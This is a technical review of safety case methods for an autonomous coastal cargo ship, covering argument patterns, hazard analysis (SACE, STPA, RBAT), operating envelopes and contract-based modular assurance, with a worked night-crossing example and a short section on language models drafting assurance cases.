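Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning components. Their client was Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a machine-learning sensor and changes to the system over time. They describe the templates as scaffolding for the user's own thinking, unlike a template for a legal will, where the user only fills in the details.

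The templates use a different notation, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which each step of reasoning can have a "side claim" explaining why the step is valid. One standard step is substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one. If the cargo ship's builder tested the camera on a trial vessel, for example, the side claim would be that the two installations are equivalent. A reviewer could ask whether mast height, vibration and spray are similar on both vessels. In GSN, an author could easily leave this step out.

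For a ship, the sensor and monitor templates are the most useful. The sensor template combines evidence from real and simulated trials with evidence about how developers built the component, and could go under G4. The monitor template has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and could support G6 and the checking program in G5. The report also lists defeaters for each template, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, such as test coverage that is too narrow. A reviewer can turn these into questions.

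None of the five templates covers choosing a manoeuvre, obeying the COLREGs or supervising from shore. Some of the performance data come from roads, including results on traffic-light detection, and a builder would have to replace these with data from the sea.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of AI, including chatbots. Based on a review of 112 studies, it sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and presents four patterns. These deal with risks that developers discover only through testing, comparison with an existing system when there are no correct answers, repeated updates, and multiple numerical thresholds.

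One of their claim types is that a system is safe while it stays within a validated envelope and moves to a safe state when it leaves. This closely matches the cargo ship's top claim. The comparison pattern suits a claim of parity with a conventional ship, and the update pattern suits navigation software that changes every few months. Lee and colleagues also found that many published cases include a claim that a system is no worse than a baseline but don't establish how safe the baseline is. An author claiming parity should avoid this weakness.

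Lee and colleagues' worked example shows how easily a comparison can look stronger than it is. In a pilot of government tender evaluation, the language model GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people, and the limit was 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system. But if those percentages are shares of tenders, the difference is less than one tender. Five or six disagreements in 200 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 5.2% to 5.8%, above the limit. Two reviewers can also agree on a wrong score. A ship's builder can use a better test, because the distance between two ships can be measured.

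Lee and colleagues say little about physical hazards and don't explain how to produce the test results they use as inputs. For the cargo ship, it makes sense to use Hawkins and Kelly's hazard-by-hazard structure as the frame, with Adelard's sensor and monitor templates beneath it, and to borrow from the 2026 set for the top claim and software updates. York's SACE patterns, which cover an autonomous system together with its environment, can supply the argument about the envelope.

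### How patterns mislead

A filled-in pattern looks finished even when it is wrong. Copying the context without checking it is probably the most dangerous mistake. SCSC gives the example of a claim that must hold seven days a week but rests on an argument valid only from Monday to Friday. Similarly, a builder might reuse a sensor argument from a harbour ferry that never sails at night for a ship that does. Every solution would point to a real report, and only the context would show that the reports do not apply. Some mismatches are harder to see, such as a test laboratory processor that is faster than the ship's.

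Vague words are harder to catch because they make a claim easier to support. "The system detects small boats in good time" fits the blank in G4 grammatically, but no trial result could contradict it. A word's meaning can also shift between levels of the argument. If "detects" at the bottom means that a camera has marked something in one image, but at the top means that the world model contains a steady track, the evidence does not support the top-level claim. The author should define such words once, as context, and check that every use matches the definition.

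Authors can also drop a branch without saying so. A blank cell for the shore operator could mean that the ship does not need one or that nobody has done the work. SCSC therefore requires the data to state when an option is unused. Hawkins and Kelly go further, saying that an author may need to justify leaving out an optional claim in their software design pattern, and that replacing such a claim with an assumption greatly reduces assurance. In the cargo ship's table, the entry "nothing else on the ship would notice the boat" is uncomfortable to read, but it shows the reviewer that the ship depends on one system.

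Where patterns come from is another reason to use them carefully. Denney and Pai describe them as a way to capture successful arguments, including approaches that have won certification. But certification shows that an argument persuaded a regulator, and the system may not have operated long enough to show whether the argument was right. A pattern with many known uses may have repeated the same mistake each time.

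### Filling in patterns with language models

Filling in a pattern by hand takes a long time. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, 2024) cites an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to 400 documents. Odu tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, both several generations old by December 2026, could fill in patterns instead.

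The test used published patterns and human-written cases for five systems: collision avoidance for drones, an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines, a drug pump, a messaging server and an AI that diagnoses eye disease. Odu translated each drawing into short logical statements, such as that a goal needs one of three possible supports. Nine experiments varied the help that the models received, which could include a worked example, information about the system and its field, and the rules of the notation. Odu ran each experiment five times and compared the output with the human-written case.

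The models did badly without help. The table gives the median scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact match measures identical wording, and semantic similarity measures closeness of meaning.

| System | Exact match, GPT-4o | Exact match, GPT-4 Turbo | Similarity, GPT-4o | Similarity, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

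These scores are only a baseline because the models wrote the cases without a pattern. Odu found that models given patterns could produce cases that complied with them but struggled with some pattern-specific relationships. Odu recommended that people and models share the work.

These scores have limited meaning because a sound argument in different words gets a low exact match. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) improves on the method by comparing the links between claims as well as the text, although the cases it examines also come from GPT-4o. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) studies the use of models to review GSN cases. According to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), a 2025 comparison found model-written cases "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify critical systems without people.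 Lee and colleagues likewise see the models as a way to speed up drafting, with people checking the result.

Those judgements rest on studies from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. A builder could test a current model with little effort by giving it the cargo ship's pattern, the envelope, the hazard list and an evidence register that contains no night trial. A good draft would leave G9.1 undeveloped; citing a night trial report that does not exist would be dangerous. The builder should also count vague limits and any branches the model drops without giving a reason.

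Ordinary software can check that the author has filled in every blank, accounted for every branch and cited only documents in the register. But someone who knows ships still has to judge whether 299 approaches by the same boat on two calm nights count as independent.

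## Fixing the operating conditions and finding the hazards

The hazard-control pattern has blanks for the operational envelope and the hazard list, and it assumes that the list is complete. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, explain how to produce both and how to argue that they are good enough. The University of York first issued SACE in 2022 and revised it in July 2026. It covers a whole autonomous system together with its surroundings, in eight stages:

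1. operating context
2. hazardous scenarios
3. safe operating concept
4. safety requirements at each level of the design
5. design
6. hazardous failures that the design introduces
7. operation outside the operating context
8. verification

In stages 1 to 3, developers settle the operating conditions and identify the hazards. They go back to earlier stages as they learn more. For example, if design work turns up a new hazard, they return to stage 2.

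| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Main claim in the argument pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Concept of the system | List of autonomous capabilities; operational domain model; operating scenarios; validation reports | The operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Domain model; operating scenarios | Analysis of the system's decisions; hazardous scenarios; validation report | The list contains every hazardous scenario |
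| 3. Safe operating concept | Results of stages 1 and 2; a definition of "sufficiently safe" | Safety requirements for the whole system; any reduced operating domains; justification report | The concept sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario |

At the end of each stage, the author fills in the pattern, using the stage's reports as evidence. In the hazard-control pattern, the stage 1 argument supports the envelope in context C2, and the stage 2 argument replaces assumption A1. SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so the cargo ship's safety case would use the top claim's comparison with a conventional ship.

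### Describing where the ship can operate

Stage 1 starts with what the ship does by itself. The cargo ship keeps a lookout, avoids collisions and follows its track along the coast, but it does not berth itself. The author then writes the operational domain model, SACE's name for the operational envelope.

The hard part is choosing how much detail to include when describing the operating conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose model includes walls but not their material, although lidar can miss a translucent wall. At sea, the category "small craft" would not distinguish a steel workboat from a fibreglass boat with a faint radar echo. But ten features with five levels each make almost ten million combinations, too many to analyse one by one.

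The safety case also describes operating scenarios, such as giving way to a crossing boat while another ship overtakes. The pattern claims that the list of relevant scenarios is complete, yet Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment. The safety case should therefore explain how hard people looked for missing ones. For the cargo ship, good evidence would include reviews by local pilots and fishermen, and a check of the scenarios against months of recorded traffic on the route.

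### An envelope with measurable limits

Filling the blank in the pattern with "good visibility, moderate seas and light traffic" would make the envelope too loose to test, because two people on the same ship could disagree about whether the ship was inside it. The table gives an envelope that software can check, with illustrative numbers.

| Condition | Limit | Reason | How the ship monitors it |
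|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At least 5 nautical miles | The cameras must pick up a small boat's light by 1.5 nautical miles | Visibility sensor on the mast; check that the cameras can see charted lights at known distances |
| Sea state | Significant wave height (the average of the highest third of waves) up to 1.25 m | Waves hide small boats and clutter the radar picture | Motion sensors; wave measurements from the radar |
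| Traffic density | Up to six vessels within 3 nautical miles | The simulations covered no more than six | Count from the world model; traffic reports from shore |
| Depth | At least 10 m at the present tide, on the track and for 1,100 m on either side | The ship needs room to turn | Electronic chart and tide data for the water ahead; echo sounder for the water below |
| Shore link | Reply within 2 seconds, with no gap longer than 10 seconds | The operator needs a current picture | The ship sends a test message every second and times the reply |

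The visibility limit is higher than the 2 nautical miles at which Rule 22 requires the boat's white light to be visible, because the technical annex to the COLREGs calculates that range for clear air, with visibility of about 13 nautical miles. By the annex's formula, a light that only just complies is visible at 1.5 nautical miles only if visibility is at least 4.4. If visibility fell to 2 nautical miles, the light would be visible only within about 1.1, too late for the ship, which has to begin its turn by 1.2. The formula applies to human eyes, so the builder still has to test the cameras, and good results might justify a lower limit.

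Each monitor has a blind spot. The visibility sensor measures only the air around the mast, so it cannot detect a fog bank a mile ahead. The traffic count is worse because it omits any boat the lookout misses, so busy water may appear quiet. The author could deal with this by surveying small-boat traffic in advance and excluding certain places and times, such as the water off a marina on summer evenings. The ship's response to breaking a limit during a voyage needs a separate argument, in stage 7.

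### Decisions that could cause harm

In stage 2, the analyst finds each point where the system has to make a decision, then compares what is really there with what the system believes is there. For the night crossing, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Is the boat there? | Is it in the world model? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hold course | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Turn to starboard early | Safe, if there is room |
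| Yes | No | Hold course | Collision |
| No | Yes | Turn to starboard | Needless turn, perhaps towards shallow water or another ship |
| No | No | Hold course | Safe |

Hawkins and colleagues describe each hazardous scenario as a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. Here, the situation is that the ship is following its coastal track, the state of the surroundings is that a boat is crossing from starboard on a steady bearing, and the decision is to hold course. They leave out the system's belief because it is a possible cause of the hazardous scenario. The two collision rows are therefore one hazardous scenario with two causes, a bad choice and a failure to detect the boat.

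False detections are easy to overlook. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, so another car could run into the back of it. A ship that turns away from a false radar echo could create a similar hazard.

### Unsafe commands

The decision table treats a turn as a single choice, but a ship can make the right choice and still turn too late or not for long enough. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers these cases. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote its 2018 handbook, treat safety as a matter of control, because accidents can happen when every component works. The analyst:

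1. defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them
2. draws a diagram of who or what gives each command, and what feedback comes back
3. considers how each command could be unsafe
4. looks for the causes

For the cargo ship, the losses include deaths in the motor boat and the loss of the ship. The hazards are passing within 500 metres of another vessel and entering shallow water. The collision avoidance system sends the command "alter course to starboard" to motion control, and the world model supplies the feedback.

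| How the command goes wrong | Example | Resulting safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The boat stays on a steady bearing and the ship holds course | The ship begins its turn before the boat is 1.2 nautical miles away |
| Given wrongly | The water to starboard is too shallow, or another ship is overtaking on that side | The system checks depth and traffic for the whole manoeuvre before it turns |
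| Given too late | The boat's skipper has already turned to avoid the ship | The system recalculates from the boat's latest movements and does not carry out an old plan |
| Stopped too soon | The ship returns to its old course while the boat is still ahead | The ship keeps its new course until the boat is past and clear |

The command could stop too soon without any equipment failing. Suppose the boat drops behind a wave and the tracker deletes it after 20 seconds without a detection, as its specification requires. The collision avoidance system then finds nothing in the way and returns to the voyage plan, also as specified. If the ship does this two minutes into a 30-degree turn that it began 1.2 nautical miles from the boat, it will pass about 280 metres from the boat, compared with about 520 if it had continued the manoeuvre. An analyst looking only for equipment failures would miss this.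 One remedy is to keep the lost boat in the world model, with growing uncertainty about its position, until the ship would have passed it.

In STPA, a controller's process model is its picture of what it controls, and a mismatch between that picture and reality is a major cause of accidents. *A Practical Methodology for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Nakashima, 2024) suggests three prompts for finding mismatches: too much trust in the inputs, too much confidence in the effect of a command, and assumptions about the situation. The cargo ship's collision avoidance system might trust a poor estimate of the boat's course, expect the rudder to respond at its usual speed, or assume that the boat will not turn.

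### A study of winter navigation

*Mitigating Unsafe Control Actions in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Farokhi, Basnet and Valdez Banda, 2025) applies STPA to a ship in the Baltic Sea in winter. It replaces the usual control diagram with sequence diagrams, which show messages in time order and so make late or missing replies easier to spot. The messages pass between the navigation system and its sensors, a remote operator, a weather service, an icebreaker and the port authority.

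Farokhi and colleagues considered two hazards. The ship may fail to detect and respond to obstacles in time, or it may be unable to adjust its route accurately. They then examined two commands, the system's request for a sensor scan and the operator's approval and monitoring of the navigation plan. They found seven ways these could be unsafe, such as scanning too late or approving an inaccurate plan. They also listed seven possible causes of the system failing to request a scan, including software errors, loss of power to the sensors, communication failure and poor maintenance.

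None of the seven causes is specific to winter, such as snow on a camera lens, and neither command is a change of course. Slides on the same work, *A SysML-Based Hazard Analysis* (2025), include a requirement to request scans only "under suitable environmental conditions". A designer who took this literally might switch off the lookout in a snowstorm, when the ship needs it most, and breach Rule 5. The study is a useful demonstration of the procedure, but STPA only provides questions that people who know winter navigation have to answer. Someone also has to replace words like "suitable" with numbers.

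### From hazards to limits, and the seabed

Simulation can supply some of those numbers. Nakashima took a hazard from an STPA, another ship appearing suddenly because the sensors had reached their limit, and ran 200 simulated crossings in which the autonomous ship had to give way. The other ship's speed ranged from 8 to 12 knots and its relative angle from 67.5 to 168.75 degrees, with the collision point always 1 nautical mile ahead. The autonomous ship passed if it stayed at least 100 metres away, with 99.5% confidence. A statistical model estimated the results for speeds and angles between the simulated ones.

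With perfect sensing, the ship met the limit in most of the range, but the distance shrank when the other ship was fast and the angle was small. When Nakashima added a small error to the perceived angle, the ship missed the limit in several encounters at angles below 90 degrees. Nakashima suggests treating these encounters as outside the envelope and providing a fallback for them, such as human supervision. A safety case that required the cargo ship's 500 metres would probably have to exclude more encounters.

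The simulation left out water depth, which is reasonable for a study of the open sea. On a coastal route, this omission would be a serious error, because a ship that avoided the boat by running aground would pass the test. Suppose the coast lies to the east and the motor boat is coming out from land. The COLREGs favour a turn to starboard, which takes the northbound cargo ship towards the shore. If the ship begins a 30-degree turn at 1.2 nautical miles, it will be about 560 metres east of its track when the boat is closest. If it turns at 2 nautical miles, as good seamanship suggests, it will be about 970 metres east. The earlier turn leaves a wider gap between the vessels but needs about 70% more room.

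This is why the depth limit in the envelope extends 1,100 metres to either side, which leaves a small margin. If the route is too narrow for that, the ship could slow down and let the boat pass ahead, but a loaded cargo ship takes time to lose speed. The author would then need simulations of both slowing and turning that include the real seabed.

### A safe way of operating

In stage 3, the author turns the hazardous scenarios into requirements for the ship's behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues recommend fixed sentence patterns that make the trigger and the response clear. For the crossing, a requirement might be: "When a vessel crossing from starboard is on a collision course, the ship shall make one turn of at least 30 degrees, beginning before the vessel is within 1.2 nautical miles, and shall stay in water at least 10 metres deep." This requirement applies to the whole ship. Requirements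 for parts such as the cameras or the rudder come in stage 4, after the designers have decided how to divide the work among them.

The concept may also include reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits for particular conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed to a safe place. The same idea could cover heavy rain, but slowing the cargo ship from 10 knots to 5 only reduces the closing speed from 14.1 knots to 11.2, because the boat keeps moving.

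| Distance at which the ship detects the boat | Ship's speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 nautical miles | 10 knots | 6.4 minutes |
| 1 nautical mile | 10 knots | 4.2 minutes |
| 1 nautical mile | 5 knots | 5.4 minutes |

At 5 knots, the ship needs to detect the boat at about 1.2 nautical miles to have its usual warning time. The reduced domain should therefore have a minimum sensor range as well as a maximum speed, and the ship should enter a fallback state if its sensor range falls below that minimum.

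### The European risk assessment tool

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) is another way to find and rate hazards. DNV developed it for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) between 2020 and 2024 to help national authorities analyse and approve preliminary designs. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session of the International Maritime Organization* suggested it to IMO in 2023.

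*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 steps in five parts. The analyst describes what the ship automates, finds the hazards, examines the mitigations, rates the risks and decides what else to do about them. The prompts for finding hazards resemble STPA's but also include commands that the receiving system rejects.

RBAT bases its rating on how often the ship is exposed to conditions that make the accident possible, how bad the worst outcome would be, and how effective the mitigations are. It does not use the probability of failure because, according to EMSA's final report on the project, a software flaw may exist from the first day and stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger it, which makes its probability hard to quantify.

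For the motor boat missing from the world model, the exposure is "medium" (1% to 10%) if small boats are nearby for 5% of the coastal passage. The worst outcome is several deaths, which is "catastrophic". An operator watching the camera pictures might notice a boat that the neural network missed, but not one hidden by spray on the lens. Under RBAT, a mitigation gets full credit only if it works whatever caused the problem, so the cargo ship's mitigations would be rated at most "moderate", the second-lowest of six levels. The analyst could split the case by cause and take credit for the operator where the network is at fault, but the spray would still need another mitigation.

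Kvinnesland and colleagues show why small craft need their own entry. A 5-knot limit in harbour may reduce the worst result of hitting another ship from deaths to injuries, but a collision at that speed can still kill people in a small boat. Kayaks also may not appear on radar, so they can present the greater remaining risk even though ships meet them less often.

RBAT is the better choice early in a project, when designers have a concept but few details. It provides ready-made lists of voyage phases and ship functions, and analysts can use it to check whether the proposed envelope and fallbacks are adequate. In *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, Rajabally and Wylie of the engineering consultancy BMT review an earlier version. They value it for risks whose likelihood nobody can estimate reliably, and think it could give equipment makers and shipbuilders a common way to discuss safety.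 RBAT could also suit the high-level risk assessment at the start of the MASS Code's approval process.

STPA is better than RBAT for finding hazards in how functions interact. When analysts examine one function with RBAT, they assume the related functions work as intended. They could therefore miss the deleted boat and the early return to course, where the hazard comes from two functions that both work as intended. RBAT also does not produce a safety case, so the safety case's author still has to put its results into a pattern as evidence.

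### One hazard list for the ship and its software

SACE deals only with hazards that come from autonomy. Hawkins and colleagues assume that other engineers analyse the conventional hazards at the same time. If the two groups work separately, they can miss hazards that involve both the software and the machinery.

Suppose one of the cargo ship's two steering pumps fails. The marine engineers may rate this as minor because the ship can still steer. The software team, however, has assumed that a 30-degree turn takes one minute. If it now takes two, the ship must start turning at about 1.28 nautical miles to pass 500 metres from the boat, but the software still allows it to wait until 1.2. The ship will pass too close, even though neither team made a mistake in its own analysis.

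The author should therefore keep one hazard list and have both groups review every entry. For the steering pump, they might add a limit to the envelope that requires both pumps to work, or a rule that the collision avoidance system turns earlier when one has failed. The software can follow that rule only if it receives the engine room's alarms, and a team studying only cameras and algorithms might not think to check that.

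## Dividing the case into modules with contracts

The safety case has to combine the work of the marine engineers, the software team, the sensor supplier, the collision avoidance supplier and the owner. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, describe how they tried to do this for an autonomous passenger ferry in one large argument that ran from the top claim down to every test report, and gave up.

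McGeorge and Glomsrud of DNV first identified everyone with an interest in the ferry and assessed its operational risks. They then built the argument in the software tool NOR-STA, which let them rate their confidence in each piece of evidence and each step, and trace that confidence up to the top claims. A single argument for safe navigation needed too many claims, with too many complicated dependencies between them. Several companies also shared the responsibility, and some did not want to show the others every detail.

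They don't report how large the argument was, so it is hard to tell whether size alone stopped them. Authors have finished very large cases in other industries, such as the air traffic control case of more than 500 pages. Secrecy is probably the harder obstacle. To argue that the cargo ship sees the motor boat, the author needs to know how the camera supplier trained and tested its neural network. But the collision avoidance supplier, which may sell a rival camera system, would read the same document.

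The ferry work came out of TRUSST, a Norwegian research project that DNV led with the university NTNU, its spin-off Zeabuz and the firm Marine Technologies. According to St. Clair's *Autonomous urban mobility*, the project used NTNU's pilot ferry milliAmpere2 and Zeabuz's planned ferry service as its reference case. It covered public trust as well as technical safety, and its reference group included the Norwegian Maritime Authority and the city of Trondheim. The head of Zeabuz predicted that winning public trust would take about as many resources as designing and building the ferry system.

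### Assumptions and guarantees

The remedy was to divide the ferry into parts and write an assurance contract for each. A contract lists assumptions and a guarantee, and a part satisfies it if the guarantee holds whenever all the assumptions hold. For example, the cargo ship's motion control system might guarantee a 30-degree turn within a minute, assuming both steering pumps work. If a pump fails and the turn takes two minutes, motion control has still satisfied its contract, so anyone who relies on the one-minute turn has to know that it depends on both pumps.

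A refinement links one part's guarantee to another part's assumption, and it is valid if the guarantee is strong enough to make the assumption true. For example, if the lookout guarantees positions accurate to 5 metres and the collision avoidance system assumes 10 metres, the refinement is valid. If the two numbers were swapped, it would be invalid, even if both products worked as their makers promised.

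```
Contract:    if assumptions A1, A2, ... of a part all hold,
             then its guarantee G holds
Refinement:  if guarantee G of one part holds,
             then assumption A of another part holds
```

The guarantee for the whole ship holds if every part satisfies its contract, every refinement is valid and the remaining assumptions about the outside world are true. An analyst can therefore look for risks in each contract and refinement separately. For a contract, McGeorge and Glomsrud ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions were true. For a refinement, they ask whether the guarantee could be true while the assumption that depends on it was false.

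The safety case then has one module for each contract and one for each refinement. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) explain in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* how this limits the work when a component changes. If the owner replaces the cargo ship's cameras, the supplier writes a module for the new ones, and someone checks that the new cameras' guarantee still covers what the collision avoidance system assumes. The collision avoidance module doesn't change. Only the person who draws up the overall structure needs to understand contract theory, so camera specialists can write the argument for the cameras in their own terms.

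Software engineers developed contracts of this kind to manage complexity. Work at the University of York by Bates, Bate and colleagues had already connected them to safety cases in *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*. In GSN, "contract" also means an element that joins two modules.

### How the ferry's parts depend on one another

The ferry's situational awareness system does the same job as the cargo ship's. A motion planning system chooses the ferry's next target position, called a setpoint, and sends it to a dynamic positioning system, which moves the ferry or holds it still with computer-controlled thrust. The deployer, the party that puts the ferry into service, sets the route and the minimum distance to obstacles.

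| Part | What it assumes | Who provides that | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour expected at that location | Nobody on the ferry | Present and predicted data on obstacles, and data on the ferry itself |
| Motion planning | A valid route and safe distance | Deployer | The ferry keeps its distance; each setpoint keeps it in a safe state |
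| | Data on all obstacles and on the ferry | Situational awareness | |
| | The ferry moves as ordered | Dynamic positioning | |
| Dynamic positioning | It receives a setpoint | Motion planning | The ferry moves to the setpoint |
| Deployer | None listed | | A valid route and safe distance |

Motion planning takes over the ferry's guarantee to keep its distance. It has to choose setpoints that stay safe despite the position and manoeuvring errors that the other modules' contracts allow.

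Motion planning and dynamic positioning rely on each other, so the safety argument usually proceeds step by step through time to avoid circular reasoning. If the ferry starts in a safe state, the first setpoint is safe, dynamic positioning carries it out, and the second setpoint depends only on what has already happened. The argument would fail if each module needed the other's result at the same instant.

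The division let McGeorge and Glomsrud start with the newest technology. They treated dynamic positioning as a single box because, although complex, it has a good track record and others had already assured it. That record applies only if the new planner orders manoeuvres like those earlier vessels performed. The listed assumption is that a setpoint arrives, which would hold even if the thrusters could not reach that setpoint in time.

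### What the 2024 ferry study established

*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) explains where these contracts came from. In its method, Assurance of Digital Assets, the analyst first describes the ferry, its surroundings and the people affected, then works out what could cause harm. This produced a contract for the whole ferry, which requires it to keep a minimum distance from any obstacle by changing its speed along a fixed path.

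In the second stage, the analyst examines one part in detail. Glomsrud and colleagues chose motion planning and used STPA to find ways its commands could be unsafe, such as sending no setpoint or ordering the wrong speed. They then turned the causes into assumptions. The risk of a badly set route became an assumption about the deployer, and the risk of errors in obstacle data became an assumption about situational awareness, which has a matching guarantee. A form records each part's responsibility, function, inputs, assumptions, outputs and guarantee.

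Simulation was meant to check whether the motion planning software satisfies its contract, but the study reports no simulation results. It explains what the contract should determine about such a test:

- **The situations to simulate.** They have to cover everything the assumptions allow, including the largest permitted errors in position.
- **The pass mark.** It comes from the guarantee, for example the distance the ferry keeps from obstacles.
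- **The simulator.** It has to reproduce the other parts as the assumptions describe them.

Glomsrud and colleagues present all three as open research questions. Their study therefore produces contracts and a list of the evidence still needed, but does not show that the ferry keeps a safe distance. The contracts give no figures for the "safe minimum distance" or the agreed accuracy, and the authors leave the other parts' remaining assumptions to later rounds of analysis. They also omit a worked example of checking a refinement, for lack of space. The ferry only changes speed on a fixed path, so its contracts do not cover turning towards shallow water, a hazard that matters for the cargo ship.

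Work since then has mostly concerned the tests. The SIMPLEX project, which co-funded the study, uses the same ferry concept. The Research Council of Norway describes its aims as automatic large-scale simulation and methods for checking that simulators represent reality well enough. *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) expresses eight COLREG rules in a notation for how measurements change over time, so that software can judge whether a simulated ship obeyed them. It demonstrates the method in one simulated situation. DNV is also funding doctoral research at York on assurance case patterns, which had not begun as of early 2026, according to DNV's *Strengthening Research Collaboration Through Reciprocal Visits*.

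### A late position in the night crossing

For the cargo ship and the motor boat, the contracts might look like this, using the limits from earlier sections:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | The ship is inside its operational envelope; the boat shows its white light | The world model includes the boat by 1.5 nautical miles and gets a new position for it every second |
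| Collision avoidance | The world model includes the boat by 1.5 nautical miles; each position is at most 5 seconds old; a 30° turn takes at most a minute; the boat keeps its course and speed | One starboard turn of at least 30°, begun by 1.2 nautical miles |
| Motion control | Both steering pumps work | A 30° turn takes at most a minute |
| Whole ship | The ship is inside its envelope; the boat keeps its course and speed | The ship passes at least 500 metres from the boat |

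The mismatch between the first two rows is easy to miss. Suppose the ship is near a brightly lit harbour, and the neural network has so many lights to process that camera images wait in a queue for 30 seconds. The world model still gets a new position for the boat every second, but each one shows where the boat was half a minute earlier. At 10 knots, the boat has moved about 150 metres since then. The error passes up through the contracts as follows:

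1. Situational awareness satisfies its contract, because a new position arrives every second.
2. The refinement is invalid, because the collision avoidance system assumes positions at most 5 seconds old.
3. The collision avoidance system starts its turn when the boat appears to be 1.2 nautical miles away. The true distance is 1.14, so the turn begins about 15 seconds late.
4. Motion control completes the turn within a minute, as guaranteed.
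5. The ship passes about 490 metres from the boat, which breaks its guarantee of 500.

Ten metres would not hurt anyone, but the delay has used up the whole safety margin. In this geometry, any delay longer than about 20 seconds breaks the guarantee. A steering pump failure at the same time makes the result much worse:

| Age of the boat's position | Closest distance, both pumps working | Closest distance, one pump working |
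|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 520 m | 460 m |
| 30 seconds old | 490 m | 430 m |

Every supplier could have passed its own tests, so one supplier's reports would not reveal the cause. It becomes obvious when someone asks whether a position could arrive every second and still be more than 5 seconds old. Software can check this too. *Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels* (2023), a forerunner of the ferry study, uses the language of Z3, a program that checks logical statements automatically. If both sides of the mismatch were written as formulas, a program like Z3 could produce the 30-second delay as a counterexample, but it could not determine how long the images actually wait.

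A published contract could leave the same gap. *Integrating scenario- and contract-based verification for automated vessels* (Hake, Reiher and colleagues, 2024) includes a contract for software that recognises head-on encounters. It assumes that data on the other ship's distance, course and bearing arrive at least once a second, and guarantees an answer within 10 milliseconds. Data that were already 30 seconds old would meet this assumption if they arrived every second, because it limits only the interval between updates. The contract also requires a bearing of at least 350° and at most 10°. A sailor understands this as a range through north, but no single number satisfies both conditions, so a program would need different wording.

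Hake and colleagues also attach a monitor to the software's inputs and outputs. The monitor checks the contract during tests and at sea, where a breach can trigger a warning or a safety measure. On the cargo ship, a monitor could catch late positions if the situational awareness system labelled each position with the time the camera took the image.

The owner can fix the mismatch by having the lookout supplier guarantee the age of its positions, or by having the collision avoidance supplier accept positions up to 30 seconds old and start the turn when the boat appears to be 1.26 nautical miles away. The second fix would leave the software only about a minute to choose a turn when positions are up to date, down from 75 seconds. McGeorge and Glomsrud expect companies to negotiate over such gaps and consider this essential to developing complex systems.

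### Assumptions nobody wrote down

If the collision avoidance supplier had not considered the age of position data, its contract would not mention it, and comparing the contracts would reveal no mismatch. An analyst might still find the problem by asking how the ship could turn too late even if every assumption held, but only by thinking of position data arriving late.

In their 2025 paper, McGeorge and Glomsrud accept that showing a list of assumptions to be complete requires strong knowledge of the technology, which comes only from assuring the whole system. The ferry study does not support the claim in their 2024 paper that its method assures completeness, including for emergent behaviour, which arises from the way parts interact. The study aims for a "more complete" set of requirements, and its contracts have gaps. Motion planning assumes that it receives "all estimated" obstacle data,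 and situational awareness guarantees to provide such data. Read literally, both statements hold even if the lookout misses a kayak altogether, because there is no estimate to pass on.

A ship can also fail even when every part satisfies its contract. For example, the tracker may delete the boat while it is behind a wave, and the ship then returns to its old course too soon. The collision avoidance guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only the start of the turn. It should also require the ship to stay on its new course until the boat is past and clear, and the contract would need to include the assumption that the boat stays in the world model until then.

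McGeorge and Glomsrud warn that such failures are very hard to find without a model of who controls what, such as the diagrams in STPA. Contracts therefore need to start from a hazard analysis. Simulation can also help if the tester makes every written assumption true and looks for cases in which the ship still breaks its guarantee. Each such case means an assumption is missing, a guarantee is too weak or a part is breaking its contract.

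Some connections between parts do not appear at their interfaces. If the lookout software and the collision avoidance software run on the same computer, a heavy load could delay both at once. Glomsrud and colleagues include a category for shared resources in their method, but the ferry's contracts have no entry for computers or networks.

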